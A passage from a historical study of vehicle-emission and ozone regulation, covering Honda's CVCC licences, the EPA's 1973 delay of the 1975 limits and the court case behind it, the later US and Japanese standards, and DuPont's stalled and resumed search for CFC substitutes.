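Honda was willing to license the CVCC to other carmakers. From the start, it had wanted a design it could license, which was one reason it modified the ordinary piston engine rather than trying to replace it. Its licences were not exclusive, so no carmaker could keep the engine from the others. A rule that in practice required the CVCC would have forced Honda's competitors to pay Honda, but it would not have shut them out of the market.

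Toyota was the first to license the engine, on 13 December 1972, while the EPA was still testing it. Toyota was Japan's largest carmaker and had sent engineers to drive the car and study the technology, so its decision was in a way a second assessment of the engine. Other companies inquired at once, and by July 1973 Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu had agreements too. Toyota and Ford bought broad rights to develop, build and sell the engine, while Chrysler and Isuzu paid for more limited access to the technology. Ford reportedly paid $3 million and agreed to substantial royalties as well. Fiat took a licence in 1974, after concluding that its own design infringed Honda's patents.

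Toyota later developed its own lean-burning engine. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, said Ford would build half a million CVCC engines for its 1977 models, although it had no immediate plans for production. By then the American companies had invested millions of dollars in catalytic converters and had begun to prepare for rotary engines. A carmaker in that position could sensibly buy a CVCC licence as insurance while hoping not to need it. Honda was still the only company selling cars with CVCC engines in 1980, when Abernathy and Ronan published their study.

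## The decision to delay the 1975 emission standards

The government accepted Honda's proof that the 1975 limits could be met but still delayed the deadline, a fact that the popular story of Honda proving Detroit wrong leaves out. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, wrote that every Honda the agency tested had met the limits "with ease". On 11 April 1973, four months after those tests, he gave the industry another year. His decision opens the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), the volume of hearings that also contains the Justice Department's memorandum on the carmakers. By then, the most important question was how many clean cars the industry could build by the late summer of 1974, when the 1975 models would go on sale.

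### A way out for one year

Congress knew the limits would be hard to meet, so the 1970 Act let a carmaker ask the EPA to suspend them for one year. The agency had 60 days to answer, and it could agree only if it found that:

1. the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
2. the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
3. the company had established that the necessary technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
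4. neither the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the matter, nor any other information had indicated that the technology was available.

Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. After three weeks of hearings, Ruckelshaus refused all five on 12 May. He said the companies had not met the third condition, because they had not shown that the technology was unavailable. The four American companies appealed to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled on 10 February 1973 in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*.

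### The forecast for car 333

The refusal rested on a forecast. Carmakers and their suppliers had given the EPA data on 500 test cars, nearly all of which relied on converters or other devices to clean the exhaust. According to the D.C. Circuit, only one of them had met the limits, a Chrysler known as car 333. None had run the required 50,000 miles. The agency therefore estimated what the best cars would emit at that distance:

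emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

By 4,000 miles, an engine has broken in and its emissions have settled. The deterioration factor measures how much emissions change after that. A factor of 2 means they double, and a factor below 1 means they fall.

Car 333 emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA multiplied this by a deterioration factor of 0.67 to get a forecast of 0.18 grams, less than half the limit of 0.41. For carbon monoxide, it multiplied 1.51 grams by a factor of 1.5 to get about 2.3, against a limit of 3.4. But in an April 1972 report, the National Academy of Sciences had used a deterioration factor of 2.5. That factor would raise car 333's hydrocarbon forecast to 0.68 grams, and the car would fail. It meets the hydrocarbon limit with any factor up to about 1.5.

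The court made the comparison with Ford's cars, for which the EPA had used factors of 0.80 and 0.83, and complained that the agency had never explained why there should be no deterioration. The comparison is a little unfair, because the EPA had corrected its factors for several things, most importantly a replacement catalyst. The agency assumed that each car's converter would be replaced once, some time after 25,000 miles. No company had tested this, and the EPA admitted that its correction was imprecise.

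It is unclear from the opinion whether the Academy's factor of 2.5 already allowed for a new catalyst. If it did not, the difference can be roughly estimated from the temporary hydrocarbon limits the Academy had recommended, which were 1.1 grams for cars that kept their first catalyst and 0.8 for cars that received a second. Reducing 2.5 in the same proportion gives a factor of about 1.8.

| Assumption for car 333 | Hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles | Factor | Hydrocarbons at 50,000 miles |
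|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 0.03 grams of lead per gallon of petrol | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| EPA, 0.05 grams of lead per gallon | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Academy's factor | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| Academy's factor, reduced for a new catalyst | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| *1975 limit* | | | *0.41* |

The car still fails, though by much less.

The other corrections made less difference to this car. Lead in petrol ruins catalysts, and the companies had mostly tested their cars on fuel with almost no lead. The EPA expected the petrol on sale to average 0.03 grams of lead per gallon, with a legal maximum of 0.05, although Texaco doubted that it could deliver anything below 0.07. At 0.05, car 333 still passes easily. But the agency had worked out the effect of lead from tests of Ford catalysts on a laboratory rig, and the two sides disagreed about how many hours on the rig equalled 4,000 miles of driving.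 The rig data suggested that lead did not make catalysts wear out faster. The EPA added 10 per cent for lead anyway, and the judges asked how the agency knew that 10 per cent was enough.

The agency had also left out some of car 333's readings because it blamed them on faults in parts other than the catalyst. It told the court that the car would pass even with those readings included. The judges accepted that this might be true, but pointed out that cars on the road would have faults too.

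The Academy put the margin of error in the manufacturers' data at 20 to 30 per cent. Adding 30 per cent to the EPA's forecast would raise it only from 0.18 to about 0.24 grams. So the forecast for car 333 depended mainly on how fast a catalyst wears out, and in May 1972 nobody had driven a car with one far enough to know.

For General Motors the evidence was weaker still, because none of its test cars had the type of converter the EPA thought best. The agency started with the untreated exhaust of a General Motors engine and used measurements taken mostly on Fords to calculate how much of the pollution an Engelhard Industries converter would remove. Its forecasts of success thus came from one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car, whereas the Academy had used 55 vehicles for its estimates. The EPA argued that a single working light bulb is enough to prove the principle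 of electric light, but the court replied that "we do not yet have one that has worked".

The court's answer was fair about catalysts, but three Hondas had passed tests in the EPA's laboratory before the judges gave it. The court was reviewing a decision made seven months before those tests, and its opinion does not mention Honda.

### Which mistake would be worse

The Act required the companies to establish that the technology was not available. The court held that they had done this with their own test results, because none of their cars had stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles. The EPA could outweigh those results with a forecast only if it showed that its forecasting method was reliable, which the judges gravely doubted. In practice, a company could meet its burden of proof with failed tests, and the regulator had to explain why the next tests would go better. This gave companies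 a reason not to try too hard, and the only safeguard was the separate requirement of good faith.

The judges defended their approach by comparing the risks of wrongly refusing a delay and wrongly granting one. George Allen, an EPA official, had said at the hearings that wrongly refusing was safer, because the agency could still relax the limits if nobody could comply in 1975. If it granted a delay and the technology then turned out to exist, he said, it would be too late to reverse the decision.

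The court took the opposite view. It thought a one-year delay would do little harm to the air, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80 per cent less hydrocarbons and 69 per cent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. But relaxing the standards late would hurt whichever company had prepared best. The judges believed this was Ford, which had worked closely with Engelhard on precious-metal converters. General Motors had mainly tested cheaper metals.

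By April 1973 the EPA had calculated that General Motors could meet the limits on at least 93 per cent of its sales, and Ford on only 55 per cent. A court that wants to protect the technical leader has to know which company that is, and if Ford led in 1972, the leader seems to have changed within a year.

The judges broadly accepted the EPA's basic demand test, under which the agency considered whether the industry as a whole could build enough clean cars, but rejected how the agency had applied it to International Harvester. That company's light trucks and utility vehicles could not meet the limits. The EPA saw no need for a delay even if those models disappeared from the market, because it reasoned that other manufacturers would satisfy the demand for new vehicles. The judges held that Congress had written the 1975 limits for passenger cars, and they removed light trucks from the rule.

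The court sent the case back to Ruckelshaus without ordering a suspension, gave him 60 days and reminded him that he could set temporary limits for 1975. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had gone too deep into the engineering. He wrote that he did not know enough about things like deterioration factors to say whether the EPA's method was sound. He would have made the agency defend it against the companies' questions before reaching a decision.

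### The Academy's report of February 1973

Five days after the ruling, the National Academy of Sciences sent the EPA a new report. The Academy concluded that ordinary engines with catalysts would pass the official test, and that manufacturers could build enough of them to meet total demand in 1975. But it doubted that the catalysts would last in everyday driving, and a majority of its committee thought a one-year suspension would be "prudent".

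The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader relied on the first part. In *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, he listed the four systems that the Academy expected to work: ordinary engines with catalysts, Honda's engine, Mazda's rotary and the Mercedes-Benz diesel. He wrote that two small Japanese companies had already done what the giants said they could not do. This was a correct answer to the technical claim.

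Under questioning at the EPA's hearings, the Academy's representatives were more cautious than their report. They explained that "will meet" meant a substantial number of models would pass, but a smaller, still significant number might not. They would not guess how serious the production problems might be. Ruckelshaus concluded that the Academy had not found the technology to be available in the legal sense. If he had concluded otherwise, the fourth condition would have prevented him from granting the delay.

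### Ruckelshaus changes his answer

The EPA held more than two weeks of new hearings in March 1973. The catalysts had improved a good deal since the refusal. Six of General Motors' latest test cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three finished within the limits, and two more almost met them.

The agency also redid its forecasts using a method meant to satisfy the court. It looked at each family of engines separately instead of relying on one good car per company. It ran a quarter of a million calculations to allow for differences between tests and between cars, and counted only the models it was 95 per cent confident would pass. Those models made up 93 per cent of General Motors' sales, 55 per cent of Ford's, and 26 per cent each of American Motors' and International Harvester's. None of Chrysler's models qualified. For the whole industry, the figure was at least 66 per cent. Ruckelshaus called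 these numbers minimums, but he did not think two-thirds of the market was enough to satisfy basic demand.

He accepted the evidence from abroad. The Senate Committee on Public Works printed his finding that rotary, stratified-charge (such as Honda's CVCC) and light diesel engines could all meet the 1975 limits. But cars with these engines could meet only "a fraction" of the demand expected in 1975.

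Americans were expected to buy at least ten million new cars in 1975. If 66 per cent of them could meet the standards, the shortfall was about 3.4 million, and Honda's entire 1972 production of passenger cars would have filled about 7 per cent of it. The other companies could not quickly build Honda's engine themselves either. Ruckelshaus concluded that they would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories, even if they all chose Honda's system immediately. Ford and Chrysler, which had reason to exaggerate, had claimed that a complete change would take ten years, but Honda itself did not think that any American car could have its system by 1975.

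Ruckelshaus was less willing to accept the industry's complaints about cost. He expected the 1975 controls with a catalyst to cost about $160 more than the 1973 equipment, with the catalyst itself accounting for $57 of the increase. The evidence suggested that cars with catalysts would use little or no extra fuel. He also rejected the idea that a failed catalyst was dangerous, since it stops cleaning the exhaust but the car drives as before.

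The remaining risk was in putting a new device on ten million cars at once. General Motors said it had cut short its usual procedures for buying and testing machinery, and that this made serious unforeseen problems very likely. Ford had found two or three times as many ways for catalyst production to go wrong as for other new parts. If a fault stopped the supply of catalysts, the assembly lines would stop.

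Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted these warnings if they had come only from carmakers. But Walker Manufacturing, which made containers for catalysts, repeated them in the strongest terms, and W. R. Grace agreed more mildly. Other suppliers were confident about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Because all of them would earn less if the government delayed catalysts by a year, Ruckelshaus wrote that their evidence "has had weight with me".

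In 1973, evidence from Walker and Grace helped to delay the standards. Both companies had won California certificates in 1964, when suppliers' evidence helped to bring a rule into force. Ruckelshaus was right to take their evidence more seriously than the carmakers' own. But a supplier also has a reason to want a slower start if it fears missing deliveries or sending faulty parts to its largest customers.

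The outcome suggests that General Motors, at least, could move faster than it had said. Constance Holden reported in *Science* that the company had called catalysts on its 1975 models out of the question, then fitted them to 85 per cent of its cars. Muskie (1975), in *Clean Air Act*, had the article printed in the *Congressional Record*. General Motors' success makes the fear of widespread stoppages look exaggerated, but it does not prove that every company could have equipped every car, because General Motors was by then working to looser limits and could choose which models to equip.

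### Catalysts for California first

Ruckelshaus saw three choices. He could require catalysts on all new cars in 1975, on none of them, or on some. He chose the third and set two groups of temporary limits. In grams per mile, they compare with the other standards as follows:

| Standard | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
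| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Temporary national limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Temporary California limits for 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

He expected the California limits to require a catalyst on every ordinary passenger car sold there, about a tenth of the national market. Elsewhere, most models could comply with changes to the engine. Time reported his estimate that about 10 per cent of cars outside California would need catalysts. Together, the two groups make up roughly one new car in five.

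General Motors and Ford had proposed starting in California, and Ruckelshaus said he was holding them to it. He preferred this to a single national limit because every manufacturer would have to learn how to make catalysts and fit them to some of its cars. A national limit strict enough to require some catalysts would have forced them on the companies with the dirtiest engines, while a company with slightly cleaner engines might have needed none.

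Ruckelshaus also expected Honda and Mazda, which sold an unusually large share of their American cars in California, to keep other companies from charging too much for catalysts there. He hoped drivers would buy the Japanese engines if they proved better, and that Detroit would then have to follow. But he admitted that strict limits were the best way to speed this up, and that earlier limits would let Honda show its strength in the market sooner. By that reasoning, the delay reduced Honda's reward for being first.

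### Good faith, and Chrysler's supplier

The second condition for a delay was that each company had made every effort in good faith, and Chrysler nearly failed to meet it. An Engelhard representative testified that Chrysler had refused to buy its catalysts partly because Engelhard had spoken so forcefully at the 1972 hearings. The EPA demanded six volumes of Chrysler's documents and held two extra days of hearings.

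The documents showed that Chrysler's engineers had treated Engelhard's catalyst as the standard to beat. In September 1972 the company nevertheless chose Universal Oil Products, whose version of the same type of catalyst it had never tested in a car. Price was a dominant reason, although the saving was only about $5 a car. Chrysler also spent about a third as much per dollar of sales on emission control as General Motors and Ford did.

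Ruckelshaus could not establish whether Chrysler had been punishing Engelhard for its testimony. He thought Engelhard's account of the crucial meeting was more likely, partly because handwritten notes by Chrysler's own staff supported it. Even so, he found "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had acted in good faith. A finding against the company might have forced it to close in 1975, and he would not risk that without being very certain. Because the penalty was so severe that he could hardly use it, suppliers had reason to doubt that it would protect them if they gave evidence against their customers.

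Ruckelshaus was also unhappy with the rest of the industry. He wrote that large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the original limits if the companies had started work on other engines, especially Honda's type, early in 1971. The claim about scale was therefore true in 1973 partly because of the companies' choices two years earlier. Ruckelshaus conceded that he had the benefit of hindsight. Before the Senate committee, he distinguished between bad faith and a bad business decision, and said it was not yet clear that the companies had made even a bad business decision.

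### Objections from both sides

Nearly all parties promptly condemned the compromise. *Time* reported that Nader called it "capitulation to the domestic auto industry, pure and simple". General Motors chairman Richard Gerstenberg said he was "dismayed". Henry Ford II promised to look for legal and political ways to soften both the temporary and the final limits, and he doubted that his company could meet even the temporary ones across its full range without expensive and untried catalysts. White (1973) wrote in *The auto pollution muddle* that all parties condemned the compromise, but Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the decision proper, and *The Wall Street Journal* applauded it.

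Before the decision, Nader argued in *The California Emission Experiment* that Honda, Mazda and Mercedes had shown the limits to be feasible, and that companies which had conspired against smog controls since the 1950s could not claim good faith. He did not say who would build the millions of engines needed by 1975. He also objected to the cost of the California plan. Universal Oil Products had testified that making catalysts for one state alone would triple or quadruple the cost of each, which Nader took to mean $150 to $200 for a converter. Ruckelshaus answered that suppliers could avoid much of the increase by using smaller or existing factories. General Motors and Ford had each said that the increase would add no more than $45 to the price of a car.

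Critics also worried about the air in cities. Ruckelshaus called the effect of the delay modest, and his staff expected no measurable difference in smog in 21 of the 26 regions that needed extra traffic controls to reduce it. But they expected no measurable difference in carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25 regions, which implies that people in the other 18 would breathe somewhat dirtier air.

Meanwhile the industry had begun to argue that the limits were unnecessary as well as impossible. In March 1973 Chrysler ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* saying that the limits were stricter than health required. At the Senate hearing on 16 April, Muskie replied that the carmakers had not disputed the health case in November 1969, when the government proposed the same reductions as goals for 1980 at a White House meeting. He quoted Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, who had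 told reporters on the day of the meeting that the companies had the technical ability and that "the question is of manufacturing feasibility". An EPA official pointed out that the industry had accepted the figures only as goals for research. Still, the head of the largest carmaker had described the problem as one of time and production more than three years before the Honda tests.

Ruckelshaus told the senators that he had asked the carmakers what they would do if he could give them two, three or four extra years. Almost all said they would keep perfecting the technology they already had, but one said it would use the time to persuade Congress that the law was wrong.

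## What happened to the standards afterwards in the United States and Japan, 1974–1981

The one-year delay of April 1973 was the first of several. American cars did not have to meet the original hydrocarbon limit until the 1980 model year, or the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. Japan had adopted nearly the same limits in October 1972. According to Sagara's thesis *Policy Networks in Japan*, which is based largely on parliamentary records, the Japanese plan was almost a translation of the American law. The Japanese government enforced two of the three limits on schedule and the third two years late.

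| Pollutant | US limit, grams per mile | Planned for | Applied from | Japanese limit, grams per km | Planned for | Applied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 | 0.25 | 1975 | 1975 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 | 2.1 | 1975 | 1975 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 | 0.25 | 1976 | 1978 |

A mile is about 1.6 kilometres, so the limits were nearly identical, although the two countries used different driving tests. Carmakers in both countries could also license Honda's engine, so the engine alone cannot explain why the results were so different.

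### Fuel, acid and jobs

In July 1973 the EPA delayed the nitrogen oxide limit by a year. The Arab oil embargo began that October, and saving fuel became as urgent as cleaning the air. Carmakers had been reducing emissions partly by tuning engines in ways that wasted petrol. In 1974 Congress used an energy law to postpone the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977 and the nitrogen oxide limit to 1978.

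In the *Science* article that Muskie had reprinted, Constance Holden wrote that by early 1975 the EPA's research left little doubt that the limits were technically feasible. The companies now argued mainly about money and jobs. They said stricter limits would force them to drop some models and lay off workers, and they wanted to keep the temporary limits for another five years.

The catalysts had also created a new problem, because they could turn the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid. A car with a catalyst gave off up to ten times as much acid as a car without one, and the acid mist could harm people with lung disease. On 5 March 1975 Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus at the EPA, cited this danger and gave the companies another year, until 1978. One of his agency's own researchers told Holden that the risk was beginning to look overblown.

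In January, President Gerald Ford had already offered the companies five years at California's looser limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide if they improved fuel economy by 40 per cent by 1980. An aide on Muskie's subcommittee thought this was a poor deal, because the 1975 models had already made most of the improvement. In June, Ford went further. His *Statement by the President* (1975) asked Congress to keep the existing temporary limits through 1981, citing acid mist, fuel economy, car prices and unemployment. He conceded that the catalysts then on the road posed no immediate danger, but he worried that the systems needed for stricter limits might produce twice as much acid.

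The acid was also a reason to build a better catalyst. Holden described a "three-way" catalyst that reduced all three pollutants in one unit and produced less acid. Nobody was mass-producing it in 1975. It worked only with a precise balance of air and fuel, so it needed a sensor to measure oxygen in the exhaust and correct the mixture.

Congress did not pass the president's freeze, so the original limits were still due to apply to 1978 models. In 1976 Elliott Estes, the president of General Motors, told *The New York Times* that the government could close the plants or put someone in jail, but "we're going to make [1978] cars to 1977 standards". Like the D.C. Circuit three years earlier, he assumed the government would never go that far, and he was right. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in August 1977, shortly before the new models went on sale.

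The 1977 amendments delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981. They also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0, starting in 1981. The EPA could allow individual models to emit up to 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile for two more years, and it did so for about a third of 1981 and 1982 petrol cars.

### Catalysts and their cost

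Most of the American industry met these limits with catalysts rather than Honda's engine. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, report that 85 per cent of 1975 models and 90 per cent of 1977 models had a catalyst. Most of the rest came from small foreign makers such as Honda and Mazda. A company could add a catalyst without redesigning its engines, and with the catalyst cleaning the exhaust, engineers could again tune the engine to save fuel. For the 1981 limits, most companies moved to three-way catalysts with electronic controls.

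Chrysler had warned in its 1973 newspaper advertisement that the original limits could add $1,300 (roughly $5,300 in 2002 prices) to the cost of buying and driving a car for five years. Several analysts later estimated that all the emission equipment on a 1981 car cost between $875 and $1,350 in 2002 prices, or about $440 to $680 in 1981 prices.

The two figures measure different things, because Chrysler's included fuel and maintenance. But the pessimists were most wrong about running costs. Two estimates suggest that the 1975 catalysts saved the average buyer between $65 and $310, after the cost of the device.

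The companies' forecasts for equipment alone were better. Before the 1981 limits took effect, the EPA expected them to add $388 to the cost of a 1979 car, General Motors $529 and Ford $596, all in 2002 prices. The EPA later found that its own forecasts had been within 20 per cent of actual costs, while the manufacturers' had ranged from 50 per cent too low to 140 per cent too high. The EPA was judging its own forecasts, but a company that only wanted to frighten Congress would not have forecast costs that were too low.

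Buyers may hardly have noticed the cost of the equipment. Chen and colleagues could not detect it in new car prices, which depended more on recessions, competition and fuel, and they concluded that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales. The equipment did cost real money, so the cost claim was partly right, but the prediction that it would badly damage the industry was wrong.

### Japan holds to the 1975 limits

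Japan's Environment Agency treated Honda's success much as Nader had wanted the EPA to treat it. At hearings on the 1975 limits, Toyota and Nissan asked for a gradual introduction, while Honda and Toyo Kogyo (Mazda) said they could mass-produce cars that complied. None of the nine makers called the limits technically impossible. The agency made the limits final in January 1974, rejecting almost every request for relief because two companies had already met them. It made one small concession to the industry's association, raising the maximum hydrocarbon emissions of any single car from 0.38 grams per kilometre to 0.39, where the association had asked for 0.40.

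By then Honda was selling a Civic with the new engine in Japan. Officials there seem to have accepted that if two companies could comply, the others could be made to catch up. Ruckelshaus had instead asked how many clean cars the whole industry could build by the deadline.

### Nobody can promise 0.25 grams

The nitrogen oxide limit was harder to meet. In June 1974 all nine makers, including the pioneers, told the agency that they could not reach 0.25 grams per kilometre by 1976. Toyota's representative explained that its nitrogen oxide catalysts did not last, according to the company's *Responses to 1975 Regulations and the Two-year Postponement of 1976 Regulations*. In September Toyota's president, Eiji Toyoda, asked parliament to keep the 1975 limits for two extra years and then reconsider the final limit, but he did not offer to meet 0.25 grams by then.

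Honda proposed a temporary limit of 0.6 grams. *The Timing of Technological Innovation* (Zhu, Takeishi and Yonekura, 2006) explains that Honda did not want a simple postponement because it would have lost the chance to show off its engine.

Many people suspected that Honda and Toyo Kogyo could do better but had agreed to keep quiet. Sagara reports that Toyoda admitted telling other makers not to speak carelessly about meeting the 1976 limit. This resembles the understanding among Detroit's carmakers in the 1950s, but Honda may have been telling the truth about what it could do. Its best car in the American tests had narrowly missed the equivalent limit. Holden wrote in March 1975 that Honda claimed it could already meet every American limit, perhaps with a catalyst. But that summer Honda told Japanese officials only that mass-producing such cars by 1978 might not be impossible.

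### The seven cities investigate

In August 1974 seven large cities (Tokyo, Osaka, Kyoto, Kobe, Yokohama, Nagoya and Kawasaki) set up their own team to check the industry's claims. Left-wing politicians governed all seven and opposed the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, which ran the country. Their voters also had reason to care about exhaust. On one day in July 1970, almost 6,000 people in a single ward of Tokyo had sore eyes and throats, which the authorities blamed on smog.

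The team questioned the carmakers in September and reported on 21 October. It concluded that the 1976 limit, or something close to it, was "fully attainable", and that Honda's engine needed only a year's preparation for mass production. It relied heavily on Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which had said they could meet the limit with a little more effort.

The report was technically weak. The team admitted that it had not obtained the makers' technical data, and an Environment Agency official dismissed its findings as assumptions and guesses. Zhu and colleagues also think it misjudged Honda's engine, which could not cut nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent without extra equipment. But the agency's own evidence was also limited, because Toyota and Nissan had refused to tell it how far they could reduce emissions and it had not examined their engines itself.

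Most of the public believed the cities. In a poll by Tokyo's government, 62 per cent of respondents wanted the limit enforced because they were sure the companies had the technology, and 16 per cent accepted the technical case for delay. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* was printing about 150 articles a year on emissions, three times as many as a few years earlier.

### A date for the final limit

The decision depended on advice from a government council, whose expert committee included Kiyoshi Iemoto of the truckmaker Hino. In January 1975 a Communist member of parliament revealed that Iemoto had passed the committee's papers to the carmakers while it was still deliberating. On 5 December 1974 the committee had recommended temporary limits of 0.6 grams for cars under a tonne and 0.85 for heavier ones. It chose 0.6, the figure Honda had proposed, because every maker except Toyota and Nissan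 said it could meet that limit. But the committee set no firm date for the final limit of 0.25.

That month the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, resigned over a financial scandal. He had called the 1976 limit technically impossible during the summer's election campaign, in which the carmakers' association gave his party 480 million yen. His successor, Takeo Miki, had run the Environment Agency and wanted to show that the party could be free of corruption. Miki told the council to reconsider. On 27 December it recommended that the limit of 0.25 grams apply in 1978, after no more than two years at the temporary level.

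The agency then set up a new board of engine specialists with no carmaker representatives, and published each company's results. In the summer of 1975 Nissan, Mitsubishi and two smaller makers said they had built cars that met the final limit, although they were not sure they could mass-produce them by 1978. Toyota and its affiliate Daihatsu called the limit almost impossible and asked for two more years, which they did not get. Most of the others were ready by early 1976, Toyota conceded in July, and in August all nine makers told the board they could mass-produce complying cars by 1978.

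Buyers had made this easier. The government cut taxes on cars that met a new limit early, and during one of these tax cuts 70 to 80 per cent of the cars sold met the limit, even though they cost more and used more fuel.

Toyota put its first three-way catalyst on sale in June 1977, and Nissan followed a month later. Toyota's *Compliance with Fiscal 1978 Regulations and Repercussions* reports that the oxygen sensor's electrode at first cracked and peeled in the hot exhaust. Toyota used three-way catalysts on larger models and two other methods on smaller ones. Honda's engine had helped keep the limit from being abandoned, but Toyota and Nissan, Honda's two largest rivals, met it mainly by other means.

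### Why Japan kept its limit

Carmakers needed until 1977 to meet the nitrogen oxide limit because good oxygen sensors and electronic fuel injection became available only in the mid-1970s. The late arrival of this technology does not explain why only Japan insisted on the limit, since American companies had begun the decade with stronger engineering. Car size is a better excuse for Detroit. Heavier cars tend to produce more nitrogen oxides, and Toyota's three-way catalysts went on two-litre engines, less than half the size of a big American V-8. Japan's success therefore does not prove that Detroit could have met 0.4 grams per mile in 1978. Size is a much weaker excuse for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, because the EPA had already expected most American cars to be able to meet those limits by 1975.

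Honda and Toyo Kogyo were too small to supply all of Japan, just as they were too small to supply America, so market share explains less than it might seem to. It probably mattered more that Japan had several medium-sized makers ready to follow them. In early 1975 *Asahi* reported that all of Honda's and Mitsubishi's cars, 56 per cent of Nissan's and none of Toyota's were expected to meet the temporary limits by 1976. Once the results were public, a large company that lagged behind smaller ones looked incompetent or obstinate. This competition helps to explain how quickly the industry complied after the government had fixed the date.

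Japan's delay lasted two years, at least as long as most of the individual American postponements. But American companies had seen the deadline move repeatedly and could expect it to move again, whereas Toyota asked for a second extension and was refused. Toyoda later wrote that the two years had allowed his company to meet the limit in all its models, though he still thought the rule "a brutal way to get the job done".

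Politics is the best-supported explanation for why Japan's date held. Between 5 and 27 December 1974, the council went from no date to a firm one after a change of prime minister, with no change in the technology. Pressure from cities was not enough by itself. At the EPA's hearings in 1975, New York City's environment chief complained that cities had to meet their clean-air deadlines while carmakers kept getting extensions, but Train granted another extension anyway. In Japan, the ruling party's opponents ran the cities, and Miki had staked his reputation on being different from Tanaka. Honda's engine gave the cities an argument that voters could understand, although the cities overestimated what it could do.

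The industry had more success with the air quality target. In July 1978, after Miki had left office, the government relaxed its standard for nitrogen dioxide from 0.02 parts per million to between 0.04 and 0.06. On the previous year's measurements, this cut the share of monitoring stations that failed from about 90 per cent to under 5 per cent, so the government had much less reason to tighten the rules for cars again.

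## DuPont and the substitutes for CFCs, 1974–1988

In September 1986 DuPont, the American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, undercut its own industry's claim that replacing them was infeasible. It wrote that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years, given the right incentives. This was only a forecast, whereas Honda had cars that the EPA could test. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making them altogether, although its main replacement had not yet passed its safety tests.

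Chemists at General Motors identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. The gases do not burn and are barely toxic, so companies later also used them in air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone there (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Sunlight breaks the molecules apart and frees their chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

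### Spray cans first

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that the company told Congress the country could safely wait two or three years for better science. DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health. It also warned about the economic cost of acting too soon, saying that industries connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

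Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would give up CFCs, switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. Gillette and others followed with pumps, roll-ons and sticks. By the time the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American maker had switched.

A DuPont spokesman complained that the timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". This was true of DuPont, which had no milder chemical ready to sell, but its customers had found they did not need one. In Europe, spray-can companies kept denying that alternatives existed, even though the European sprays sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

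### The research that stopped

DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that the company identified HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. That year DuPont published its finding that several compounds were safe enough for the ozone layer and had the right physical properties for some, but not all, uses of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe add that every candidate was either too toxic or too expensive.

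DuPont then stopped funding its work on substitutes. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, dates the halt to shortly after Ronald Reagan's election, when the threat of new rules disappeared. The scientific case also seemed to be weakening, because the National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, gave a commercial reason, writing that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

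Heckert had a point, since no refrigerator maker would pay several times as much for a gas that cooled no better. But the halt also meant that the lack of substitutes in 1986 was partly DuPont's own doing, much as Detroit's earlier choices had left it without clean engines in 1973. The sums were modest. Linden puts the cost of the late-1970s research at $15 million, while Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts it at $70 million. Falkner says that once regulation was certain, DuPont committed more than $75 million in 1988 and 1989 alone.

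### The letter of September 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause, but it made ozone a political issue again. The following March, EPA officials confronted the industry with three studies showing that CFC production would keep growing unless governments limited it, although DuPont had been insisting that the market was mature. In June two DuPont scientists modeled rising production and found significant ozone losses in almost every case.

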